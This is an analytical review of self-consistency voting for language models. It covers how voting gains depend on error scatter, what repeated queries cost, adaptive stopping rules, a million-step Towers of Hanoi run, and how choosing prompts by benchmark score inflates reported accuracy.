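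The ceiling depends on the model, prompt and sampling temperature. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the temperature on mathematics problems. Higher temperatures made single answers less accurate but raised the accuracy that voting eventually reached, which was often highest near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, lower temperatures worked better, because a small vote can't reliably identify the model's most likely answer when the answers are widely scattered. The matrix experiments are consistent with this, since they used temperatures of 0.4 and 0.5 and a vote of only seven answers.

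### Whether errors still scatter in reasoning models

A model that thinks at length might make fewer mistakes but repeat the same ones. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the result. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, drawn at random, were identical:

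$$C = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and $n_a$ is the number of those equal to $a$. If the wrong answers are 6, 6, 6 and 9, $C$ is 6/12, or 0.5. If all four differ, $C$ is 0.

Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when Althoubi counted only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so it isn't only because the problems the model still gets wrong after reasoning are harder.

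More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems where voting can fail because fewer than half of the eight samples are correct, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors of a single answer, both for models with reasoning and for those without.

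Newer models still have a gap between voting accuracy and coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models and sampled 16 answers to each. The vote was correct 78.4% of the time, while coverage was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the sampled answers could have succeeded.

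Ma and Zhang then looked for ways to correct the vote. They collected eight more answers from the same model and replaced the winner only if enough of the new answers agreed on a different one. This never happened when they required seven or eight to agree, and a threshold of five or six rarely made a difference. The new answers mostly confirmed the original vote or did not agree with each other.

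Having the model write programs worked better. A computer ran the eight programs, and if at least six gave the same answer, it replaced the one chosen by vote. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. The experiment doesn't establish that running the code caused the improvement, since asking for a program may also lead the model to use a different method. But it suggests that changing the approach to a problem is more likely to correct a persistent mistake than sampling more answers.

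Majority voting still compares well with many more elaborate ways of using extra samples. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared several methods on mathematics and science questions, including choosing the output with the highest score and having a model revise its answer repeatedly. Simple majority voting generally did best, for models with and without long reasoning. Wu and colleagues' results with reward models are an exception, but they depend on a second model whose scores favour correct solutions.

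### Seven votes on the matrices

Hersche and colleagues sampled seven answers to each disentangled prompt and took the most frequent. Without worked examples, this voting raised accuracy by 1.8 points for GPT-4 (nine of 500 puzzles) and 1.6 points for Llama-3 (eight puzzles). With the 16 examples discussed earlier, the gains were 1.0 and 0.2 points. Each gain is about one standard error or less if the runs with and without voting are treated as independent samples. Both runs used the same puzzles, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but the paper doesn't report how many answers voting corrected and how many it made wrong. All four differences are positive, which makes a small benefit plausible.

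Compared with a single answer, voting reduced errors by 21% for GPT-4 without examples, close to the quarter that Althoubi measured on MATH-500, but by only 10% for Llama-3. On GSM8K, it reduced PaLM's errors by 41%. Voting may help less on the matrices because the prompts asked for only the missing numbers. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of voting to the many routes that lead to a correct answer, but a model that writes no steps has few ways to vary its route. In their tests, voting also helped less when LaMDA wrote bare equations instead of sentences, raising accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.5%.

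With disentangled prompts, the program can take a separate vote on each attribute, which makes the most likely answer easier to identify. Suppose a model gets each of three values right 60% of the time, independently, and each has only one possible wrong value. The correct value leads by 60% to 40% in each vote. If the program voted on complete panels instead, the correct panel would have a probability of 21.6%, and each of the three panels with a single mistake would have 14.4%. Seven samples would often be too few to show this smaller lead.

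Voting didn't solve the problem with arithmetic. The earlier results by rule already include seven votes, and arithmetic was still by far the weakest rule for both models. Many of the errors look systematic, such as continuing "8, 7" with 6 when subtraction gives 1.

Suppose the correct value is 1, but a model answers 6 half of the time and 1 only 30% of the time, with the rest of its answers scattered. Seven samples would include the correct value in 92% of cases, but it would win the vote in only about 27%, slightly less often than a single sample would be correct. Hersche and colleagues don't report how often the correct value appeared among the seven answers, so it's unclear how many failures were of this kind. In the others, the model may never have produced the correct value, or the correct value may have been its most likely answer but lost the seven-sample vote by chance.

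Voting can only select the answer that the model gives most often under a given prompt, so the highest accuracy it can reach depends on the prompt. With seven votes in both cases, GPT-4 got 27.1% of the arithmetic values right with entangled prompts and 73.6% with disentangled ones. Splitting the attributes evidently made the correct value the most frequent answer in many more puzzles.

### Better answers or better reasoning

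The model writes each reasoning path without seeing the others, so voting can't improve any of them, but it could still select answers that come from better reasoning. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested whether it does by sampling one, five and 20 answers from four models for each of 100 GSM8K problems.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, the model was asked for the answer again without any reasoning. A reasoning path scored 0 if the two answers matched, because the model may not have needed the path, and 1 if they differed.

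| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, five votes | Faithfulness, one answer | Faithfulness, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 |

GPT-5.2's gain with five votes is the only statistically significant change in accuracy. Its faithfulness score barely changed, which is consistent with voting improving the answer without changing the reasoning. Mehta attributes Claude's results to "overthinking", suggesting that the model second-guesses itself when it has to produce several paths. This explanation is hard to accept, because each path is generated without information about how many others there are. The faithfulness score is an average over individual paths, so it should stay about the same whether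 there is one path or five. Claude's jump from 0.270 to 0.891 points to some other difference between the runs.

The accuracy figures may also be unreliable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 78% with one answer, well below the 88.6% that the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B reached on GSM8K in Pushkin and colleagues' tests. Mehta limited responses to 1,024 tokens and, when a response had no clear answer, took the last number in the text as the answer. Some of the apparent reasoning errors may therefore have been truncated or misread outputs, and some of GPT-5.2's gain may have come from outvoting them.

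The probe measures whether a reasoning path changes the model's immediate answer, not whether the reasoning is good. A path scores 1 even if it turns a correct immediate answer into a wrong one, and 0 even if it soundly derives an answer that the model could also give immediately. Comparing the paths behind winning and losing answers, and checking their steps, would test more directly whether voting selects better reasoning.

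An answer can win the vote even if some of the reasoning behind it is flawed. Wang and colleagues show two sampled reasoning paths for the question of whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. Both reach the correct answer, no, and count equally in the vote, but one relies on population figures that are not quite right for either city.

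## What the repeated queries cost

GPT-4's best score on I-RAVEN took 21 queries per puzzle, because Hersche and colleagues asked about three attributes separately and sampled seven answers to each question. The table shows how many of the 500 puzzles each model solved as the number of queries grew.

| Predictive prompts | Queries per puzzle | Queries in total | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
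| Entangled, one answer | 1 | 500 | 374 | 395 |
| Disentangled, one answer | 3 | 1,500 | 457 | 416 |
| Disentangled, vote over seven answers | 21 | 10,500 | 466 | 424 |

For GPT-4, splitting the attributes added two queries per puzzle and raised the score by 16.6 points. Voting added another 18 queries per puzzle and raised the score by a further 1.8 points, or nine puzzles. Each additional puzzle solved therefore took about 12 extra queries with splitting and 1,000 with voting. For Llama-3, the figures were about 48 and 1,125.

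Some of the gain from splitting the prompt could have come from using more queries. An entangled prompt with three votes would test this, but the study didn't include that run. It reports accuracy by rule for entangled prompts with seven votes, and those rates imply that GPT-4 got about 225 of the 1,500 missing values wrong. With disentangled prompts and seven votes, it got 68 values wrong and failed 34 puzzles, or one puzzle for every two wrong values. The same ratio would give about 112 failed puzzles for the entangled prompts, an accuracy of roughly 78%. This estimate is crude, but it is so far below the 91.4% that GPT-4 reached with three disentangled queries that the extra queries alone can't explain the gain.

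### Nine puzzles out of 500

If two runs of $n$ puzzles have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 2.3 points for the gain from splitting and 1.7 points for the gain from voting. The 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 21 points for splitting and −1.5 to 5.1 points for voting.

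The runs were not independent, however, because they used the same puzzles. If voting corrected $b$ puzzles and spoiled $c$ others, the standard error of its gain, measured in puzzles, is

$$\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

It depends on how many puzzles changed in either direction. The published totals give only the difference, $b - c = 9$, which is consistent with very different values of $b$ and $c$.

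| Corrected by voting | Spoiled by voting | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 3.0 puzzles | 3.0 |
| 20 | 11 | 5.6 puzzles | 1.6 |
| 43 | 34 | 8.8 puzzles | 1.0 |

A net gain of nine puzzles would be good evidence that voting helps if voting corrected nine and spoiled none, but it could easily be chance if voting corrected all 43 earlier failures and spoiled 34 other puzzles. Only a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison can distinguish these cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models by the differences in their scores on each question, and the same reasoning applies to comparing two techniques on one model.

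Sampling answers at random also adds noise to the scores. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points, or 1 to 2 points if researchers average over repeated answers. Hersche and colleagues already had seven answers to every disentangled prompt, so they could have scored each answer separately and averaged the results to get a less noisy single-answer baseline without new queries.

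### Queries, tokens and money

A count of queries is easy to make before an experiment starts, but it ignores how long each query is. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, also measure cost as the total number of tokens and as the price charged for them:

$$c = \alpha_1 n_{\text{in}} + \alpha_2 n_{\text{out}}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their prices. If the software requests several outputs for one prompt at the same time, the user pays for every output but pays for the input only once.

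The three measures can give very different results on the matrices. Suppose that the instruction takes 20 tokens, the values of one attribute take 30, each answer takes one token per attribute, and an output token costs four times as much as an input token. Suppose also that a worked example adds 30 tokens to a disentangled prompt.

| Technique | Queries | Tokens | Price, in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
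| Entangled, one answer | 1 | 113 | 122 |
| Disentangled, one answer | 3 | 153 | 162 |
| Disentangled, seven answers requested together | 21 | 171 | 234 |
| Disentangled, seven answers requested separately | 21 | 1,071 | 1,134 |
| Disentangled, 16 worked examples, one answer | 3 | 1,593 | 1,602 |

With these numbers, going from one entangled answer to seven disentangled answers multiplies the queries by 21 but only nearly doubles the price, provided the software requests the seven answers together. The 16 worked examples add no queries, but the prompts that include them are the most expensive in the table. The examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy in the 2024 study.

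Voting adds so few tokens only because the answers are so short. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, one disentangled answer per attribute would take 3,153 tokens and seven would take 21,171. Token use would then rise almost in proportion to the number of queries. This is usual with reasoning models, for which output makes up most of the bill.

Wang and colleagues prefer the token count as a general measure because it reflects both price and waiting time. But it is a poor guide to waiting time when queries can run in parallel. Seven votes on a matrix take little longer than one if the provider has capacity, whereas seven steps that each need the previous answer must run one after another.

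### Comparisons at an equal budget

A technique that uses 20 queries should outperform a rival that also gets 20, not just a single answer. Wang and colleagues compared seven techniques this way, allowing each at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, on five datasets of mathematics, common-sense and multi-step factual questions. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period, so the results are now historical.

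Self-consistency with chain of thought used this budget for 20 independent answers. In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answered, read one another's answers and tried again, using 18 queries over three rounds. Reflexion had the model criticise its own answer and retry, with up to ten attempts and nine critiques. Self-consistency matched or beat both on all five datasets. It also beat least-to-most prompting in most cases, although least-to-most prompting had outperformed chain of thought on symbolic tasks in its inventors' own comparison. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, asking the model to plan first and then taking a vote did better than ordinary self-consistency.

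The debate results help explain why. In the first round, the six copies answer independently, so debate and self-consistency are identical up to the sixth query. After that, each copy reads what the others wrote, which makes every query longer and the answers more alike. Wang and colleagues measured a fall in the variety of answers from round to round. A mistake that several copies share early can therefore spread to the others, which can't happen when samples are independent.

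Tree of thoughts was an exception, but only with the stronger model. This technique has a model propose several partial solutions, judge which are promising and continue from those. Wang and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With GPT-4, it did much better than self-consistency, which levelled off early even with 100 samples. With GPT-3.5, self-consistency did clearly better, although the researchers had improved the prompt that GPT-3.5 used to judge partial solutions. The technique evidently needs a model that can judge partial solutions well. The game may also put self-consistency at a disadvantage, since several different expressions can make 24 and split the vote.

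### Gains with Gemini 2.5

Newer models have less room to improve on the older benchmarks. *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Loo, 2025) tested this with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The figures here come from the first version, dated 28 October 2025. Loo later changed the title and concluded more strongly against the method.

Using 20 reasoning paths instead of one raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.4% on HotpotQA and 1.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of paths, so 20 paths used about 20 times as many tokens as one. The accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 rose from 98% with one path to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

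These differences amount to very few questions. Loo used only 250 for the Flash-Lite tests, so 0.4% is one question and 1.6% is four. If Pro answered the same number, it got five wrong with one path, two with three paths and one with 15. Loo acknowledges that the datasets may have been too easy. The method was also not quite self-consistency, because the answer was chosen by another model that read all the reasoning paths, not by a program that counted votes. The test shows that 20 paths improve accuracy too little to justify the extra queries on questions a model nearly always gets right, but not how they would perform on harder ones.

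*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) used questions that were harder for the system it tested, an agent in which Gemini 2.5 Flash alternated between reasoning and calls to tools such as a search function. One alternative to voting was a single revision, in which the model reread its finished attempt and could correct the answer without using the tools again.

| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens per question | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA tokens per question |
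|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.7% | 3,720 | 38.3% | 9,162 |
| One attempt and a revision | 85.9% | 4,752 | 39.2% | 12,399 |
| Vote over three attempts | 79.2% | 11,434 | 44.4% | 27,846 |
| Three attempts, merged by the model | 87.7% | 13,945 | 42.8% | 35,398 |

On the GSM8K word problems, a revision raised accuracy by 10.2 points and used 28% more tokens, while a vote raised it by 3.5 points and used three times the tokens. On HotpotQA, the revision barely helped, and the vote raised accuracy by 6.1 points. This makes sense if many HotpotQA failures came from searches that never found the right page, since rereading the same material can't supply a missing fact. Simhadri concludes that repeated attempts gain more accuracy per token on problems that depend on reasoning than on those that depend on tools. That holds for merging, but the plain vote gained more points on HotpotQA than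 on GSM8K.

The GSM8K result needs some caution because a single attempt scored well below what the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B managed from the question alone. The agent set-up may have been causing errors that the revision then repaired. Simhadri also tested Reflexion, which had the highest accuracy on HotpotQA at 46.0%, but its retries stopped as soon as the answer matched the known solution, which is impossible when the answer is unknown.

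### Stopping when the leader is safe

Fixed voting spends as much on a question with an obvious answer as on one that divides the model. Adaptive sampling instead draws answers one at a time and stops when the leading answer is unlikely to lose its place. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common rule, which dates from 2023:

1. Sample an answer and add it to the count.
2. Find the number of votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$.
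3. Calculate the probability that the leader would stay ahead of the runner-up with unlimited sampling.
4. Stop if this probability exceeds a threshold, such as 95%, or if the number of samples has reached a limit. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Let $q$ be the leader's true share of the votes that go to either of these two answers. If every value of $q$ is equally likely before sampling, the probability in step 3 is

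$$\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}{\int_{0}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}$$

Three identical answers give a probability of 93.8%, so sampling continues. A fourth raises the probability to 96.9%, and sampling stops. If one of the first four answers disagrees with the rest, the leading answer needs six votes to one, which gives 96.5%.

On the matrices, stopping after four identical answers would save three of the seven queries without changing the result, because the remaining three votes could not outnumber the first four. A puzzle whose first four answers agreed for all three attributes would take 12 queries instead of 21. The saving grows with the size of the full vote. Stopping at four samples instead of 40 saves 90% of them, but with a small risk that the full vote would have chosen another answer.

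Close contests remain expensive. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, give the approximate number of samples for a small gap as

$$\frac{4\bar{p}}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers, $\bar{p}$ is their average, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of choosing the wrong leader. If a model gives four answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a 5% risk requires about 420 samples. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number. All this effort identifies only the model's most frequent answer, which, as Bay and Yearick stress, can be wrong however many samples support it.

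Huang and colleagues reduce the number of samples by using more information from each one. At the end of a reasoning path, the model assigns a probability to every answer option, and the software normally draws one option and discards the rest. Their method keeps all the probabilities. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it needed 46.4% to 95.6% fewer reasoning paths than adaptive rules that use only the answers, and the reduction was largest when the leading answers were nearly tied. The test used three small open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The method requires a fixed list of answers and access to the model's probabilities. Hersche and colleagues could not get these probabilities for the successors of GPT-3.

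Other savings depend heavily on the conditions. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) describes a method that gives each new sample to the question whose leading answer is least certain. At a temperature of 0.8, the method matched a vote over 64 answers with 6.8 times fewer samples on average. At a temperature of 1, where answers vary more, the factor was only 3.1. Both figures come from questions where the model's most frequent answer is correct. In practice, nobody knows in advance which questions those are, and the method also uses samples on questions where a wrong answer has a narrow lead.

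*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also gives harder questions more samples. If all the questions are available from the start, its method needs up to 75% fewer samples on the GPQA science questions than an equal allocation does. If questions arrive one by one, the saving is up to 55%, and the method draws four answers to each question before setting the rest of its budget, since disagreement among them suggests a harder question. The method aims to match the answer that a vote over unlimited samples would give, even when that answer is wrong.

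A stopping rule can also consider how reliable each answer seems. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports about 70% less computation than fixed voting on GSM8K with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, while preserving accuracy. With the larger Gemma 3 27B, weighing reliability took 41% less computation than stopping by vote counts alone, and accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.5%.

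*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out that deciding when to stop separately for each question leaves the total cost unknown until the end. Methods that divide a fixed budget among many questions, such as the one by Feng and colleagues, avoid this. In *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez show that when customers pay by the reasoning path, a provider could add unnecessary paths and reorder them so that each one appears to have been needed.

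### A million steps without an error

Heavy splitting and voting are much better value when a single mistake ruins the whole task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Reasoning models tested earlier in 2025 had usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out every move.

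Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a long reasoning stage, and made every move a separate task. The prompt contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other.

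The error rate for a single answer was on the order of one in 1,000. That would be excellent on most benchmarks, but the chance of completing a million moves without an error would be practically zero. Suppose each answer is correct with probability $p$ and all errors fall on one alternative. The chance that the correct answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

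With $p = 0.999$, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error. A lead of three raises this to 99.9%. Each additional vote in the required lead reduces the error rate per move by a factor of about 1,000, so one more vote per step allows a task to be about 1,000 times longer with the same chance of success.

If $c$ is the cost of one answer, $s$ is the number of steps and $k_{\min}$ is the smallest lead that gives the desired chance of success, the expected cost is approximately

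$$\frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{2p - 1}$$

Because $k_{\min}$ grows with the logarithm of $s$, the total number of queries grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. For the 20-disk puzzle, the total is about 3.15 million queries, or three per move. A fixed vote over five answers would take 5.2 million queries and, under the same assumptions, still fail about 1% of the time.

Splitting the task is essential to keeping the cost down. If each query covered $m$ moves, the vote would need whole sequences of $m$ moves to match, and the cost would rise by a factor of $1/p^{m-1}$. With $p = 0.999$, this factor is about 2.7 for 1,000 moves per query and about 22,000 for 10,000.

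The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. The formula helped in choosing the model, since an expensive model that makes fewer errors can cost more overall than a cheap one that needs more votes. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate among the proprietary models tested, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost.

Voting worked so well because errors were rare and seldom repeated. In two runs on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both runs. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, rather than trying to repair them. The error rate rose to roughly 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, and discarding such answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both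 wrong. If a share $v$ of the answers passes the length and format check, the expected cost is divided by $v$.

Many of GPT-4's arithmetic errors on the matrices looked systematic rather than random. When a wrong value is the most frequent answer, requiring a larger lead would only make the vote more likely to select that value.

The Towers of Hanoi prompt also supplied more structure than any of the matrix prompts. It contained a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, so the model only had to apply it to one position at a time. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They gave the model the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to divide the problem and vote on the proposals, and they call the results promising.

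## Choosing prompts by their benchmark score

A language model's weights stay fixed while researchers try out prompts on it, but the researchers learn from the scores. Someone who tests several prompts on problems with known answers, keeps the best one and reports its score is fitting the prompt to those problems, much as training fits a model's weights. Let $f(x_i; p)$ be the model's answer to problem $x_i$ with prompt $p$, and let $y_i$ be the correct answer. The researcher picks

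$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i; p) = y_i\right]$$

Here $p$ can include the temperature, the number of votes and the way of splitting a puzzle as well as the wording. The winning prompt may be better than the others, or it may have suited these $N$ problems by luck, and its score on the same problems isn't enough to tell which.

### Tuning choices in the matrix study

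Hersche and colleagues made at least four choices by comparing scores.

| Choice | What they report | What they don't report |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A grid search on 50 I-RAVEN problems, which led to 0.5 for GPT-4 and 0.4 for Llama-3 | The values they tried, the scores, and whether the 50 problems were separate from the 500 test puzzles |
| Wording | A different prompt for each model, because one prefix helped GPT-4 and hurt Llama-3 | How many wordings they tried, and on which puzzles |
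| Technique | Seven combinations, with each model's best score going into the main comparison | The winner's score on new puzzles |
| Model | GPT-4 instead of the newer GPT-4o, which did worse in initial tests | The size of the difference |

The description of GPT-4's best run as one without worked examples needs qualifying. The prompt contained no solved puzzles, but the researchers used the answers to at least 50 puzzles to set it up. These choices are not unusual, and the researchers disclose them.

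### The selection effect

Suppose that a researcher compares ten equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85%, on 50 problems. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{50}} \approx 5.0 \text{ points}$$

Some prompts will score above 85% by luck and others below, and the researcher keeps the highest. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. An exact calculation using whole numbers of problems gives 7.3 points. The researcher would report about 93% for a prompt that gets 85% of new problems right. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*.

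The table gives the average excess for other cases, using the same normal approximation.

| Equally good prompts | 50 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 7.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |

Adding problems helps more than limiting the number of prompts. Going from 16 prompts to four cuts the excess by less than half, while using ten times as many problems cuts it by more than two thirds.

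These figures assume that the scores are independent, which is unrealistic when every prompt is tested on the same problems. If the 50 problems happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, but only luck that differs between prompts affects which one wins. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 reduces the 8 points to 4. At that correlation, exactly one of any two prompts would give the right answer on about 6% of problems, compared with about 26% if they were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes the same effect among image classifiers, which make such similar mistakes that researchers can reuse a test set for longer than independence would suggest.

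The excess is also smaller when the prompts differ in quality, because part of the winner's lead is then real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate as

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

where $s$ is the spread of true accuracies and $e$ is the part of the measurement error that differs between candidates. If both are 5 points, the best of ten prompts leads the average by about 11 points, and half of that lead disappears on new problems. The choice was still worth making, since the prompt is more than 5 points better than average, but the reported score is too high.

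These effects are probably small in the matrix study. If the 50 tuning problems were among the 500 test puzzles, they made up a tenth of the total, so an excess of 8 points on them would raise the final score by only 0.8 points. For GPT-4, whose scores vary less by chance because its accuracy is higher, the increase would be about 0.5 points. Neither amount could explain the 16.6 points GPT-4 gained from disentangled prompts. But voting added only 1.8 points, and the researchers tuned the temperature for the voting runs, so overlap between the tuning and test problems could account for a noticeable part of that gain.

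Choosing the best of the seven combinations adds little more to the score. For GPT-4, only the single-answer version scored close to the best combination. If the two were equally good and their scores independent, picking the higher score would add about 0.7 points on average. For Llama-3, the four combinations that used disentangled predictive prompts scored between 83.2% and 85.0%, and the best was only about half a point above their average.

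Studies with fewer problems show larger effects. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 new ones. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Part of this gap exists because the reference value is for a weighted mix of the shortlisted prompts, not the winner alone. The gap was still large enough to change decisions. After random search on the mathematics questions, using the winner's score to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt gave the right answer in only 21 of 44 cases.

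The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of problems and report its score on another, usually called *held-out* problems. A program generates I-RAVEN's puzzles, so new ones are easy to make, and most of the extra work is running the queries.

### Held-out examples behind few-shot results

Early papers on GPT-3 and similar models reported that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough for a new task. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers had often used many more examples to choose the prompt. They tested choosing a prompt using only the five examples it contained.

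Their task was to complete facts such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covered 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts for each, and nine models from 82 million to 175 billion parameters. One way to choose was cross-validation:

1. Leave one of the five examples out of the prompt.
2. Measure how much probability the model gives to that example's correct answer, using the other four as worked examples.
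3. Repeat for each example, and average over the possible orders.
4. Keep the prompt with the best average.

Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, which Perez and colleagues identified by its held-out accuracy. The chosen prompts closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. With most of the smaller models, the chosen prompt beat the average one only about 56% of the time.

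Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated what models could learn from a few examples, but the size of the overestimate is less certain. They seem to have picked the best prompt by the same test accuracy that they report for it, measured on 120 questions for each kind of fact. With a dozen prompts to choose from, some of its 5 to 7 point lead is probably luck. The comparison with an average prompt doesn't have this problem, and the weak performance there of prompts chosen with five examples is enough to show that five are too few to choose a prompt reliably.

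### Why prompts might overfit little

A prompt is *overfitted* if it does much better on the problems used to choose it than on new ones. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this happens less than one might expect, because there are relatively few plausible prompts. A short English sentence can encode few of the quirks of particular problems, whereas a network with billions of adjustable weights can memorise its training data.

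A simple bound makes the argument precise. For one prompt fixed in advance, the chance that its measured accuracy on $N$ independent problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. To cover every prompt that a search might return, give each a probability $P(\text{prompt})$ before looking at the data, and allow it a share $\delta P(\text{prompt})$ of the total risk of failure $\delta$. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total risk is at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$ equal to each prompt's share gives

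$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{prompt})} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2N}}$$

The bound holds for all prompts at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, however the researcher searched. It is tighter for prompts assigned a higher probability $P$ beforehand. If every sequence of seven tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is equally likely, $\ln(1/P)$ is about 76. Akinwande and colleagues instead took the probabilities from a language model, which assigns far higher probability to ordinary sentences than to strings of random tokens.

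Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, provide suitable figures for a numerical example. They had a Gemini model rate prompts for detecting hate speech, after an introduction that mentioned the task. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives these limits on the gap:

| Prompt | $\ln(1/P)$ | 50 problems | 500 problems | 50,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 | 45 points | 14 points | 1.4 points |
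| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 26.9 | 55 points | 17 points | 1.7 points |
| A 30-word question listing race, religion and other characteristics | 83.3 | 93 points | 29 points | 2.9 points |

The guarantee is strong with 50,000 problems but nearly useless with 50, where it allows a chosen prompt to do 45 points worse on new problems. The actual drop may be much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible prompt and in 95% of samples. For ten prompts fixed in advance and given equal probability, the bound allows a gap of 23 points on 50 problems, while the average excess worked out above is about 8.

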